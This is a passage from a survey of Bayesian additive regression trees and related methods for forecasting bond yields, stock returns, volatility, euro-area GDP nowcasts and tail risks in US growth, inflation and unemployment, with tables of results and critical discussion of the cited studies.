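The direct version produced better distributions for maturities up to seven years. For the one-year yield, its CRPS was 14 percent better than the benchmark's even though its squared error was 11 percent worse, so the gain probably comes from the width of the distribution. Huber and Rossini point out that this yield hardly moved while the Federal Reserve held short-term rates near zero, and a flexible model can quickly narrow its intervals in such a period. A linear VAR for the yields with coefficients that drift over time improved the one-year CRPS by 25 percent, so trees were not essential for this gain, but the VAR did worse than the benchmark at maturities of seven years and beyond.

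Huber and Rossini do not report significance tests, and near-zero interest rates dominate their test period. They also do not include a forecast of no change, a common benchmark for interest rates. Its absence matters for the most impressive result, the 9 percent gain at 15 years. Suppose the 15-year yield typically changes by 0.25 points a month. If 9 percent of the variance of these changes were predictable, the typical predicted change would be 0.075 points. That is worth almost 1 percent a month on a bond whose price falls by 12 percent when its yield rises by one point. Such a large profit is unlikely in a market as heavily traded as US Treasuries, so the benchmark they used may have done worse than a no-change forecast.

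### Stock returns and monotone BART

Monthly stock returns are mostly noise, and a flexible model can easily fit that noise. One way to restrain it is to use prior knowledge about the direction of an effect. Chipman, George and colleagues (2016), in *High-dimensional nonparametric monotone function estimation using BART*, introduced a version called monotone BART. For each predictor $x_i$ that the researcher selects, it requires

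$$f(x') \ge f(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_i > x_i \text{ and all other predictors are equal}$$

A sum of increasing functions is increasing, so constraining each tree is enough to make the whole model increasing in a predictor. Within a tree, a leaf's value cannot exceed that of any neighboring leaf that covers higher values of the predictor. For example, a tree that splits twice on profitability can have leaf values of −0.1, 0 and 0.2, from lowest to highest profitability, but not −0.1, 0.2 and 0. If the effect should be negative, the researcher first reverses the predictor's sign.

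The monotonicity constraint makes fitting harder because the exact formula that averages over all leaf values no longer applies. The algorithm instead changes a small part of a tree at a time, holds the other leaf values fixed and calculates the averages numerically. In a simulation with five predictors and 500 observations, monotone and ordinary BART were about equally accurate when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, but monotone BART was clearly more accurate when the noise was larger. This makes it promising for stock returns, which are noisy.

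Chipman and colleagues tried Bayesian additive regression trees on the returns of 1,531 firms in December 1981, a month they picked at random from 594. They predicted each firm's return minus the average return of all firms that month. The four predictors, measured a month earlier, were the firm's market value, its previous return, its gross profit relative to its assets, and the growth of its assets. A linear regression explained 5.8 percent of the variance.

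Ordinary BART estimated a lower noise level than the linear regression, a sign that it was fitting some of the noise. Monotone BART's noise estimate was centered on the linear regression's estimate. The effects fitted by monotone BART were close to linear, with hints of curvature for three of the four predictors. Chipman and colleagues call ordinary BART's fitted surface for previous return and market value "quite absurd".

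Chipman and colleagues then trained the models on a random 75 percent of the firms, predicted returns for the other 25 percent and repeated this 200 times. Monotone BART and linear regression had very similar errors, and ordinary BART did slightly worse. These predictions are out of sample, but they are not forecasts, because the models are trained on other firms' returns from the same month, which an investor would not yet know. Chipman and colleagues also note that the effect of asset growth can change sign from month to month, so a constraint that is right for December may not hold in January. The test avoids this problem because it uses a single month.

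### A test through time

In *Searching for Dusty Corners*, Carvalho, Linnainmaa and McCulloch (2019) tested ordinary BART more realistically. Their data cover 629 months of US stock returns up to 2015 and include 33 characteristics for each firm, but exclude very small firms. They fitted default BART separately to each month's returns, using characteristics from the month before. To predict a new month's returns, they averaged the functions fitted to earlier months, typically the previous 120.

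The correlation between predicted and actual returns was 0.055 for BART, 0.048 for linear regression, 0.047 for random forests and 0.041 for a single tree. BART was the most accurate, but its predictions could explain only about 0.3 percent of the variance of returns, compared with 0.2 percent for linear regression. Carvalho and colleagues give no standard errors for these correlations. They also report correlations of up to 0.071 for BART, but those predictions use an average over all months, including later ones, so investors could not have made them at the time.

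Averaging over months probably helped because the default prior on leaf values is far too wide for stock returns. Suppose firms' returns relative to the average range from −60 to 100 percent in one month. The default prior then gives the fitted function a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.055 implies that the predictable part has a standard deviation of only about half a point. The fit for any single month will therefore be very noisy, but averaging 120 fits shrinks the noise by a factor of 11 if it is independent from month to month.

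Carvalho and colleagues examined where BART departs from a linear model, using ten predictors and averaging over all months. A linear function reproduced 73 percent of the variation in BART's predictions, and a sum of flexible one-predictor functions reproduced 87 percent. Some of the largest departures were among the 7 percent of stocks with the highest idiosyncratic volatility, which common market factors do not explain. The linear function predicted higher returns than BART for most of these stocks. This suggests that nonlinearity matters mainly for a small group of unusual stocks, which is consistent with BART's small overall advantage.

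Tree methods may lose this advantage in smaller markets. Choi, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Alpha Go Everywhere*, found that regression trees predicted international stock returns worse than linear models when there were few observations, although neural networks did better than linear models.

### Volatility

Few studies test BART directly on other financial series. In their 2026 survey, Besher and colleagues discuss several forecasting versions of BART but mention no application to asset prices. The student thesis *Predicting Cryptocurrency Price Volatility* proposes a version of BART with changing variance, but the more thorough studies of volatility use other machine learning methods.

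These studies forecast realized volatility, which researchers calculate from intraday returns. The usual benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022) compared HAR models with regression trees, neural networks and penalized regressions for the stocks in the Dow Jones index. Machine learning was more accurate even with only the same three predictors, especially at longer horizons. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater persistence, since shocks to volatility fade very slowly.

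Kılıç (2026), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, compared machine learning with stronger econometric models, using the S&P 500 index and 40 individual stocks at horizons of one, five and 22 trading days. One day ahead, the best model was a HAR model that switches between unobserved volatility regimes. At 22 days, it was generally a linear model with long memory, in which the influence of past shocks fades slowly. XGBoost and four types of neural network sometimes beat the basic HAR model, but they did not systematically beat the best econometric model. Adding predictors and re-estimating the models more often did not change this.

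The two studies are compatible, because a method can beat HAR by capturing persistence that HAR misses, while a specialized linear model may capture that persistence better. Future tests of BART on volatility should therefore compare it with long-memory and regime-switching models, and add a linear component to BART to model the persistence.

### Bond premiums, currencies and credit

A bond risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from holding long-term instead of short-term bonds. Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni (2021), in *Bond Risk Premia with Machine Learning*, single out neural networks and extreme trees, a relative of random forests, among the methods they studied. They published a corrigendum with Tobias Hoogteijling that year. Hoogteijling, Martens and van der Wel (2022) then reconsidered the conclusion that machine learning forecasts these premiums better than linear regression.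 They found that level, slope and curvature factors predict the premiums well when calculated from changes in yields, but not from yield levels. A flexible method may therefore look better than it is when compared with a linear model that uses poorly constructed factors.

The closest evidence on exchange rates concerns a treed Gaussian process, which uses a single tree with a Gaussian process in each leaf. *Exchange Rate Fundamentals, Forecasting, and Speculation* tests it on black-market currency rates against linear models and a random walk. Models based on economic fundamentals beat the random walk when they were given the future values of those fundamentals, which traders do not have. In simulated real-time trading, the treed model had the best profits, accuracy and market timing. However, black markets exist where governments restrict currency trading, so the result may not apply to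 major currencies. *Are precious metals a hedge against exchange-rate movements?* (2016) uses BART itself, but to study hedging.

Credit risk models usually predict whether a borrower will default. BART can do this by treating the sum of trees as a score and converting it into a probability with the normal distribution function. A score of −2 corresponds to a default probability of 2.3 percent, and a score of −1.5 to 6.7 percent. In 2010, Zhang and Härdle used a Bayesian additive classification tree to model credit risk, an early application that Prado and colleagues cite.

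### Why returns are hard to predict

The main difficulty is that little of the variance in returns is predictable. Carvalho and colleagues use about 1.15 million monthly returns, but if only 0.3 percent of the variance is predictable, these are about as informative as 3,500 observations of an outcome that is half predictable. Even that overstates the information in the data, because the returns of different firms in the same month are correlated. For a single stock index with 600 months of data and 1 percent predictable variance, the equivalent is six observations. No method can learn a complicated function from so little information, though a linear model has the advantage of few coefficients to estimate.

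The relations between predictors and returns also change over time. In Carvalho and colleagues' data, the monthly correlation between predicted and actual returns was clearly negative in some months and clearly positive in others. Using a longer history reduces noise but gives more weight to relations that may no longer hold. Profitable patterns can disappear because investors trade on them.

Selecting the best of many results can make a weak method look good. If a researcher runs independent tests of 20 worthless models, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5 percent level. Hindsight can also enter a test if researchers know the predictors from earlier studies of the same data. One precaution is to start from a very broad set of predictors and use only information available at the time. *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (Li, Rossi and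 colleagues, 2025) does this with firms' accounting data.

### From accuracy to profit

An investor could buy stocks whose predicted returns are one standard deviation above average and bet against stocks whose predicted returns are one standard deviation below. If monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlations that Carvalho and colleagues report imply that this strategy would earn 1.11 percent a month before costs with BART and 0.96 percent with linear regression.

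Trading costs could easily erase the difference of 0.15 points. If each purchase or sale costs 0.1 percent of its value, replacing all the stocks on both sides every month costs 0.4 percent, and replacing 60 percent of them costs 0.24 percent. If BART's predictions required full replacement and the linear ones only 60 percent, the linear strategy would earn slightly more after costs. Turnover is a concern because BART's most important predictor, the previous month's return, changes every month.

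Volatility forecasts are useful mainly for managing risk. Banks use them to estimate value at risk, a loss that they should exceed on only, say, one day in 100. Kılıç also compared the models' value-at-risk estimates and found that the rankings varied more than those based on forecast errors, but that machine learning again had no systematic advantage.

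## Estimating current GDP from monthly data

A central bank that sets interest rates in mid-April does not yet know how much the economy grew between January and March. Statistical agencies calculate GDP quarterly, and the first estimate for the euro area appears about 30 days after the quarter ends (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025, *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*). Forecasters therefore use monthly data to estimate GDP for the current or latest quarter, and call the result a nowcast. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) lists nowcasts from the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta and the European Central Bank (ECB), among others.

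The monthly data arrive at different times too. Huber and colleagues used six series for each of four euro-area countries:

| Series | When it becomes available |
|---|---|
| Economic sentiment indicator | Next-to-last working day of the month |
| One-year-ahead interest rate | Right after the end of the month |
| Purchasing managers' index, a business survey | First working day of the next month |
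| New car registrations | Two and a half weeks after the month |
| Industrial production | About six weeks after the month |
| GDP | Six weeks after the quarter |

A forecaster at the start of May has the surveys for April, but industrial production only for February.

### Monthly GDP as an unobserved series

Huber and colleagues combine these series in a mixed-frequency version of BAVART. The model is monthly, and the 250 trees in each equation can split on five lags of all six series. Monthly GDP growth is not observed, so the algorithm draws it along with the trees.

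The quarterly figure restricts these draws. Quarterly growth compares the average level of GDP in three months with the average in the three months before, which in logarithms gives

$$y^Q_t=\tfrac19\,y_t+\tfrac29\,y_{t-1}+\tfrac39\,y_{t-2}+\tfrac29\,y_{t-3}+\tfrac19\,y_{t-4}$$

Here $t$ is the last month of the quarter and $y_t$ is monthly growth at a quarterly pace, or three times the growth from one month to the next. If GDP grows by 0.2 percent every month, $y_t$ and quarterly growth are both always 0.6 percent. The first month of the quarter has the largest weight because its growth raises the level of GDP in all three months.

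The table shows two invented paths for a second quarter with a lockdown, in percent growth from one month to the next.

| | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | 0 | −6 | −12 | 6 | 6 |
| No rebound | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in second-quarter growth | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

After multiplying by three, the first path gives second-quarter growth of 0 − 4 − 12 + 4 + 2 = −10 percent, and the second gives the same result, 0 − 4 − 6 + 0 + 0 = −10 percent. March's fall lowers second-quarter growth by four points but first-quarter growth by only two.

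If GDP stays at its June level through the third quarter, third-quarter growth is 6 percent on the first path and zero on the second. Both paths give the same second-quarter figure, so the model has to rely on the surveys, production and car registrations to distinguish between them.

### Drawing the missing months

A linear VAR draws the missing months with forward filtering, backward sampling, a standard method. It moves forward through the sample, updating a mean and a variance for monthly GDP growth as data arrive, then moves backward to draw a complete path. A mean and a variance are enough because a linear function of a normal variable is also normal.

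This rule does not hold for trees. Suppose last month's growth has a normal distribution centered on −1, and the trees predict growth of 0.6 this month if last month's growth was above −1 and −1.5 if it was below. If the noise is small, the distribution for this month has two peaks. Each peak can split again next month, and a mean and variance are not enough to describe the resulting distribution.

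Huber and colleagues therefore replace the trees with a linear approximation for this one step. Each iteration of their algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the trees by backfitting, using the current draw of monthly GDP growth.
2. It regresses the trees' fitted values on the lagged data. With $X$ for the lagged data and $F$ for the fitted values, the coefficients are $\tilde A = (X'X)^{-1}X'F$.
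3. It runs the standard filter as if $\tilde A$ were the coefficients of a linear VAR, which produces a new draw of monthly GDP growth.

The trees produce the nowcast, and the linear approximation affects it only through the estimated monthly history. Published GDP limits the error in past quarters because the monthly path has to match it. The current quarter has no published figure yet, and the approximation is likely to fit the trees worst in months with extreme data. Huber and colleagues report that the filter's distributions for monthly GDP were slightly narrower than those from the trees but otherwise very similar.

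They also tested the method on simulated data with three, five or seven series and 150 to 350 months. The series followed a linear VAR until the last 25 months. The unobserved monthly series then fell for 20 months, to six standard deviations below zero, before jumping well above zero for the last five. Over 150 repetitions, the tree model's average error in estimating this series was 7 to 13 percent lower than that of a linear mixed-frequency VAR. In the example they plot, the tree model's intervals missed the true series mainly at the start of the rebound.

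This shows that the trees still help despite the approximation, but measuring how much the approximation reduces accuracy would require a comparison with an exact method. The simulated crisis also contained 25 unusual months for the model to learn from, whereas the real data contained at most six.

### How the German tree isolates the pandemic

The single tree for German GDP growth described in the background section had eight leaves before the pandemic. Its first question is whether the previous month's estimated GDP growth was below −1.392. If not, the fitted value depends on the previous month's industrial production and economic sentiment:

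| Growth in industrial production | Growth in sentiment | Fitted GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.774 | Any | 1.594 |
| Below 1.774 | At least 0.899 | 0.833 |
| Between −1.610 and 1.774 | Below 0.899 | 0.246 |
| Below −1.610 | Below 0.899 | −1.018 |

The other four leaves apply after a month of very weak GDP growth, and their values range from −9.588 to 2.447. Adding the first half of 2020 does not change any of the eight leaves. It puts six observations in the new leaf, which applies only when industrial production growth was below −16.960 in the previous month.

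Huber and colleagues identify these observations as the six months from January to June 2020. This dating is hard to reconcile with the threshold, because European lockdowns began in March and production had not collapsed before January or February. If the leaf holds all six months, it gives the same fitted value to the collapse in April and the start of the recovery. The tree also could not have sorted the months this way in real time, because the production figure for March, which determines the leaf for April, came out in mid-May.

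The full model has a fixed number of trees, 250, so it can also fit the pandemic data by changing a few and leaving most as they were. In practice, this means reusing a tree that previously contributed little, although Huber and colleagues describe it as adding new trees.

### Why sparse leaves widen the forecast

A leaf with few observations has an uncertain value. With $n$ observations, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$, the posterior variance of a leaf value is

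$$\left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_\mu^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The prior matters here because $\sigma_\mu$ grows with the range of the outcome. With 250 trees, $\sigma_\mu$ is 0.16 points if growth has ranged over 10 points and 0.63 points if it has ranged over 40 points. The table gives the posterior standard deviation of one leaf value when the noise has a standard deviation of one point.

| Observations in the leaf | Range of 10 points | Range of 40 points |
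|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

If 100 of the 250 trees place the current month in a leaf with one observation, and their errors are independent, the prediction has a standard deviation of 5.3 points under the wider prior. With 50 observations per leaf and the narrower prior, the standard deviation would be 1.1 points. The actual difference is smaller because the errors are not fully independent. The data determine the sum of the trees more precisely than the separate leaf values.

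Huber and colleagues found that their intervals for monthly GDP were wider when the predictors were further from their usual values, most clearly during the pandemic but also during the financial crisis. Log scores in early 2020 generally improved as the number of trees rose from one to 150 and changed little after that.

### Results for four countries

The test covers Germany, Spain, France and Italy from 2011 to mid-2020. It produces three nowcasts per quarter, using the data as they stood on each date. The benchmark is a linear mixed-frequency VAR that is otherwise identical, and both models have constant variance. In the table, an error ratio below one and a positive gain in the total log score favor the trees.

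| Country and month of the quarter | Error ratio, through 2019 | Error ratio, through mid-2020 | Log score gain, through 2019 | Log score gain, through mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 58 | 217 |
| Germany, 2 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 60 | 95 |
| Germany, 3 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 21 | 58 |
| Spain, 1 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 120 | 1,518 |
| Spain, 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 91 | 437 |
| Spain, 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 62 | 314 |
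| France, 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 33 | 93 |
| France, 2 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 34 | 406 |
| France, 3 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 16 | 388 |
| Italy, 1 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 55 | 512 |
| Italy, 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 37 | 229 |
| Italy, 3 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 20 | 278 |

Before the pandemic, the trees gave more accurate point nowcasts than the linear model in 10 of the 12 cases, and six of these gains were significant at the 10 percent level. When the sample included the first half of 2020, the linear model was more accurate in eight of the 12. The difference was largest for Germany at the end of the quarter. The reported errors imply that the trees typically missed German growth in the two pandemic quarters by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the linear model.

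The trees had the better log score in all 12 cases, and every gain was significant through 2019. With 2020 included, seven gains were significant, none of them for France.

### Better predictions or better-stated uncertainty?

Smaller errors explain only a little of the gain in log scores. In the first month of the quarter, the trees' error for Germany through 2019 was 9 percent below the linear model's. If both models had been well calibrated, an error reduction of that size would have raised the log score by about 0.1 per quarter, or 3.5 over the 36 quarters, but the actual gain was 58. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from other differences between the forecast distributions, mainly in their width.

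Both models understated the uncertainty even in normal times. In the same German nowcasts, outcomes were spread about 1.9 times as widely as the trees implied and 2.6 times as widely as the linear model implied. The trees came closest for Italy, where this ratio was 1.1 by the third month. After the first half of 2020, the ratio for the trees was above two in all 12 cases, though still lower than the linear model's in 11 of them.

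The prior on the noise variance also put the linear model at a disadvantage. Huber and colleagues gave both models a strong prior, with about half the weight of the data, to prevent large noise estimates during the pandemic and force the trees to fit more closely. The trees can still widen their forecasts through uncertain leaf values, but a linear model with constant variance has little scope to do so. Stochastic volatility would have given the linear model another way to widen its forecasts, and might have closed much of the gap.

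### Infections and mobility

Huber and colleagues then added two series to the tree model: the number of new COVID-19 infections and an index of Google data on visits to shops, workplaces and transit stations. Both series are zero before 2020. The table shows the log score of each nowcast. The nowcasts for the first three months estimate growth in the first quarter, and those for the last three estimate growth in the second.

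| Country and data | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, original | −30 | −23 | −32 | −350 | −6.3 | −4.9 |
| Germany, extended | −11 | −2.3 | −12 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| Spain, original | −190 | −337 | −322 | −538 | −6.7 | −5.4 |
| Spain, extended | −78 | −94 | −3.3 | −6.7 | −4.8 | −4.2 |
| France, original | −925 | −721 | −697 | −1,919 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
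| France, extended | −346 | −15 | −107 | −9.1 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| Italy, original | −319 | −292 | −308 | −6.3 | −3.8 | −3.6 |
| Italy, extended | −93 | −5.7 | −30 | −4.6 | −3.7 | −4.0 |

A score of −350 means the outcome was about 26 standard deviations from the center of a normal forecast, so the original model had given the actual German figure almost no probability. It gave a reasonable distribution for the second quarter by April only in Italy. In the other three countries its scores recovered in May, probably because first-quarter GDP and March industrial production had been published by then. Its distributions therefore widened only after the lockdowns had begun to affect the official figures.

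With the two extra series, most of the improvement came earlier, in April. The series helped even in January, when there were few infections and no downturn to detect. Huber and colleagues explain that adding two series that suddenly depart from zero is like adding an intercept that can change from January 2020 on. The size of that change is uncertain, which widens the range of the forecast.

This is useful, but a harmless new series that suddenly moved away from zero might also have widened the forecast. A forecaster in January 2020 would have had little reason to choose these two series, so the January and February results depend partly on hindsight.

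### Other ways to handle the pandemic months

Dropping the extreme months is the simplest alternative. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024), Schorfheide and Song did this for a linear model of 11 US series. The model's forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020 but afterward about as accurate as the median professional forecast. The paper's July 2020 version describes the outlook as quite pessimistic, because the model treated the fall in activity as long-lasting.

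Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the pandemic months in the sample but multiply the standard deviation of all shocks by a factor $s_t$, which equals one before March 2020. For US monthly data, the estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Estimation divides each month's data by its factor, so April 2020 counts for about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month with the same values. Under the prior, the factor's excess over one is expected to shrink by 20 percent a month after May. At that rate, the factor would still be about 2.3 in May 2021, which keeps the forecast intervals wide.

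Partly discounting the pandemic months may be better than discarding them entirely. *Pandemic Priors* gives these months their own intercepts, with a prior that controls how much of the data the intercepts absorb. Dropping the months is the extreme case, where the intercepts absorb everything. *Pandemic Priors* finds that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the signal from these months.

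These methods require the researcher to recognize that something exceptional has happened and to specify when it began. Trees can isolate unusual months without this information, which is an advantage when a shock has no obvious date. The advantage matters less for the pandemic because its date was obvious.

Coefficients that change over time are a less promising solution. Huber and colleagues argue that a model with a sudden break would have too few months after the break to estimate new coefficients, and that slowly drifting coefficients would not adapt fast enough to the jumps of spring 2020. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not compare the trees with these models or with any of the methods designed for the pandemic.

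### Nowcasts since the pandemic

Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, included the stronger linear model that was missing from the 2020 test. They compared BART, Gaussian processes and linear regression, each with and without stochastic volatility, in nowcasting US GDP growth and inflation from 1990 to mid-2023 with up to 116 monthly predictors. They used mixed-data sampling (MIDAS), which predicts the quarterly figure directly from monthly values. MIDAS does not estimate monthly GDP, so BART needs no linear approximation.

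BART was the least accurate of the three types of model. The best BART version had an average absolute error of 3.14 points for annualized GDP growth, compared with 2.95 for the best Gaussian process and 2.96 for the best linear model. Its CRPS was also the worst, at 2.43, compared with 2.28 for the Gaussian process and 2.24 for the linear model. The ranking was similar for inflation.

The next table shows how the choice of method affected the CRPS for GDP growth, averaged over all versions of the models. The numbers are approximate percentage differences from linear regression, and positive numbers mean that the method did worse.

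| Forecast made at the end of | BART | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter, month 1 | −6 | −17 |
| Previous quarter, month 2 | −11 | −19 |
| Previous quarter, month 3 | −6 | −13 |
| Target quarter, month 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Target quarter, month 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Target quarter, month 3 | 18 | 10 |

The nonlinear methods helped before the target quarter began, but BART did worse than linear regression once data from that quarter began to arrive. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the difference between the full-sample and pre-pandemic results mostly to the second quarter of 2020. Their nonlinear nowcasts barely changed when the monthly data collapsed, while the linear ones extrapolated the collapse. For trees, this is consistent with their flat predictions beyond the range of past data, which may also explain the large errors for Germany at the end of the quarter in the earlier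 test.

A weak reaction can be an advantage when the monthly data overstate a slump. In early 2009, the linear model predicted that the previous quarter's deep fall in GDP would continue, whereas the Gaussian process nowcast was almost exactly right. Hauzenberger and colleagues respected the publication dates but used final data rather than the figures available at the time, so their results are less realistic in this respect than those of Huber and colleagues.

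*Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) tests forecasts of US GDP growth for the next quarter rather than the current one. BART with constant variance and a version that models the full set of quantiles both had a better CRPS than a linear autoregression. This agrees with the pattern in the table, although a simple autoregression is easier to beat than a linear model with monthly data.

Other tree methods have had some success with nowcasts. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (2025) found that a random forest gave the most accurate nowcasts of Dutch GDP on average from 1992 to 2018, before the pandemic.

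The ECB's main models use linear equations with stochastic volatility and corrections for outliers. The ECB also tested a quantile regression forest, a random forest that predicts a full distribution. Eraslan and colleagues report that from 2022 to mid-2025, the forest's early forecasts for each quarter were less accurate than those of the main models, but its forecasts toward the end of the quarter were more accurate, especially in 2022. Over a longer period starting in 2017, the forest did slightly worse. They recommend it as a cross-check on the main models.

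## Forecasting the tails of growth, inflation and unemployment

Tail risk is the possibility of an outcome far from the expected one, such as a deep recession or a surge in inflation. For growth, economists measure it with growth-at-risk, the value that growth should fall below with a small probability, usually 5 or 10 percent. If a central bank expects growth of 2 percent next quarter and puts 5 percent growth-at-risk at −3 percent, it estimates a 1-in-20 chance that growth will be below −3 percent. For inflation and unemployment, policymakers often worry more about the upper tail.

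Research on growth-at-risk expanded after Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone reported in 2019 that financial stress greatly reduces the low quantiles of US growth but leaves the high ones almost unchanged. A flexible model seems suited to this pattern, because a linear equation with constant variance moves all quantiles by the same amount.

### Two routes to a tail forecast

Quantile regression models the tails directly. It estimates a separate equation for each quantile by minimizing the quantile score over past data, so financial stress can have a large coefficient for the 5 percent quantile and a coefficient of zero for the 95 percent quantile. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, in a sample of 200 quarters, only about ten lie below the 5 percent quantile, and the estimates for that quantile depend heavily on them.

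The other approach is to model the whole distribution, for example with a VAR, and calculate the tails from it. Every quarter of data then helps to estimate the mean and the variance, but the accuracy of the tails depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the shocks.

A symmetric shape may be less of a handicap than it seems. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino argue that a linear model with stochastic volatility can produce the pattern that Adrian and coauthors found, because expected growth falls in a crisis while the variance rises. Suppose the forecasts are normal, with these invented values in percent:

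| | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm quarter | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 5.8 |
| Crisis quarter | 0.0 | 3.5 | −5.8 | 5.8 |

Both forecasts are symmetric, but only the lower tail moves, falling by five points. If one quarter in ten is a crisis, growth over all quarters also has a heavy lower tail. Average growth is then 2.25 percent, and growth of −4 percent or less is nearly seven times as likely as growth of 8.5 percent or more, which is equally far from the average.

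According to Clark and colleagues, earlier tests by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino support this argument. Bayesian quantile regression forecast the tails of growth much better than classical quantile regression, but Bayesian linear regression with stochastic volatility did about as well and sometimes better. A tree model therefore has to forecast better than a linear model with changing variance to show that nonlinearity helps in the tails.

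### A real-time test on 23 US series

Clark and colleagues used that linear model as their benchmark in the real-time test for 1997–2020 described in the background section, with estimation samples beginning in 1973. They also included two other models for comparison, a Bayesian quantile regression for each variable on all the lagged series and a small VAR of five series with stochastic volatility and coefficients that drift over time.

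The table gives energy scores for growth, inflation and unemployment together, relative to the benchmark. A value below one means the model forecast better than the benchmark. The second column shows whether each model keeps the variance of the shocks constant or models it with stochastic volatility (SV) or trees (hBART).

| Model for the mean | Variance | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
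|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | 1.109 | 1.100 | 1.089 | 1.075 |
| Linear | hBART | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Linear, small, drifting coefficients | SV | 0.977 | 1.004 | 0.980 | 0.947 |
| BAVART | Constant | 1.011 | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.933 |
| BAVART | SV | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| fullBART | Constant | 1.035 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.917 |
| fullBART | SV | 1.006 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.929 |
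| fullBART | hBART | 1.007 | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.908 |

One quarter ahead, the trees made little difference, and the small VAR with drifting coefficients had the best score. The trees' advantage grew with the horizon, reaching 9 percent at 12 quarters for fullBART with hBART, the version that also lets trees link the shocks to different series. Most of the gains at longer horizons were statistically significant. errorBART, which its designers hoped would adjust quickly after large surprises, was the weakest tree model.

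The advantage of fullBART with hBART was also fairly stable over time. It stayed ahead of the benchmark throughout the test period when forecasting four, eight and 12 quarters ahead, and its advantage at eight and 12 quarters was significant in a test for changes in relative accuracy. At one quarter ahead, the benchmark led for most of the period. An earlier version of the study, which used data ending before the pandemic, gave similar results.

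### Why changing variance matters less with trees

Allowing the variance to change improved the linear VAR's joint score by 7 to 10 percent. Adding stochastic volatility to fullBART improved its score by 3 percent one quarter ahead but worsened it by about 1 percent 12 quarters ahead.

A linear VAR with constant variance averages the variance over calm and turbulent periods, so its forecast intervals are too wide in calm quarters and too narrow in turbulent ones. When Clark and colleagues added stochastic volatility or hBART to the linear VAR, its intervals changed sharply. But for fullBART, all three treatments of the variance gave almost identical intervals for inflation and unemployment and similar ones for growth.

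Suppose growth falls by an extra three points whenever credit is tight. A linear VAR would make large negative errors in those quarters, and stochastic volatility would account for them with a higher variance. Trees can include the three-point drop in the predicted mean, which leaves smaller and more even errors. The estimated shock variances were much smaller in fullBART than in the linear VAR.

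Small errors within the sample could also mean that the trees were fitting noise, but two findings make this less likely. First, the constant-variance tree models forecast well out of sample, whereas a model that had fitted noise would have produced intervals that were too narrow. Second, Clark and colleagues simulated data from linear VARs with stochastic volatility, so the variance truly changed over time and the mean had no thresholds. Tree models with constant variance still recovered the true mean function well, while a linear VAR with constant variance did poorly.

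The finding is about how useful a variance model is for these forecasts, and it does not mean that the variance of US shocks was constant. At the one-quarter horizon, where the mean is hardest to improve, stochastic volatility still improved the forecasts of both BAVART and fullBART by almost 3 percent.

### Better point forecasts or better shapes?

A forecast distribution can have a lower energy score because its mean is more accurate or because its shape is better. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues shifted each model's distributions so that their means matched the benchmark's, then recalculated the scores. Any remaining gain must come from the spread, tails, asymmetry or links between variables. The table gives the results for fullBART with hBART in percentage points.

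| Horizon | Total gain | Gain with the benchmark's mean | Gain from the better mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 quarters | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 quarters | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 12 quarters | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.9 |

At the three longer horizons, about two thirds or more of the gain came from better point forecasts. A more accurate mean usually improves both tails of a forecast, so better tail results don't by themselves show that a model has learned anything about extreme events.

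### Results by variable and tail

The next table gives quantile scores for fullBART with hBART, again relative to the linear VAR with stochastic volatility. The 10 percent quantile represents the lower tail and the 90 percent quantile the upper tail.

| Variable and quantile | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 10% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
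| GDP growth, 90% | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Inflation, 10% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Inflation, 90% | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Unemployment, 10% | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment, 90% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

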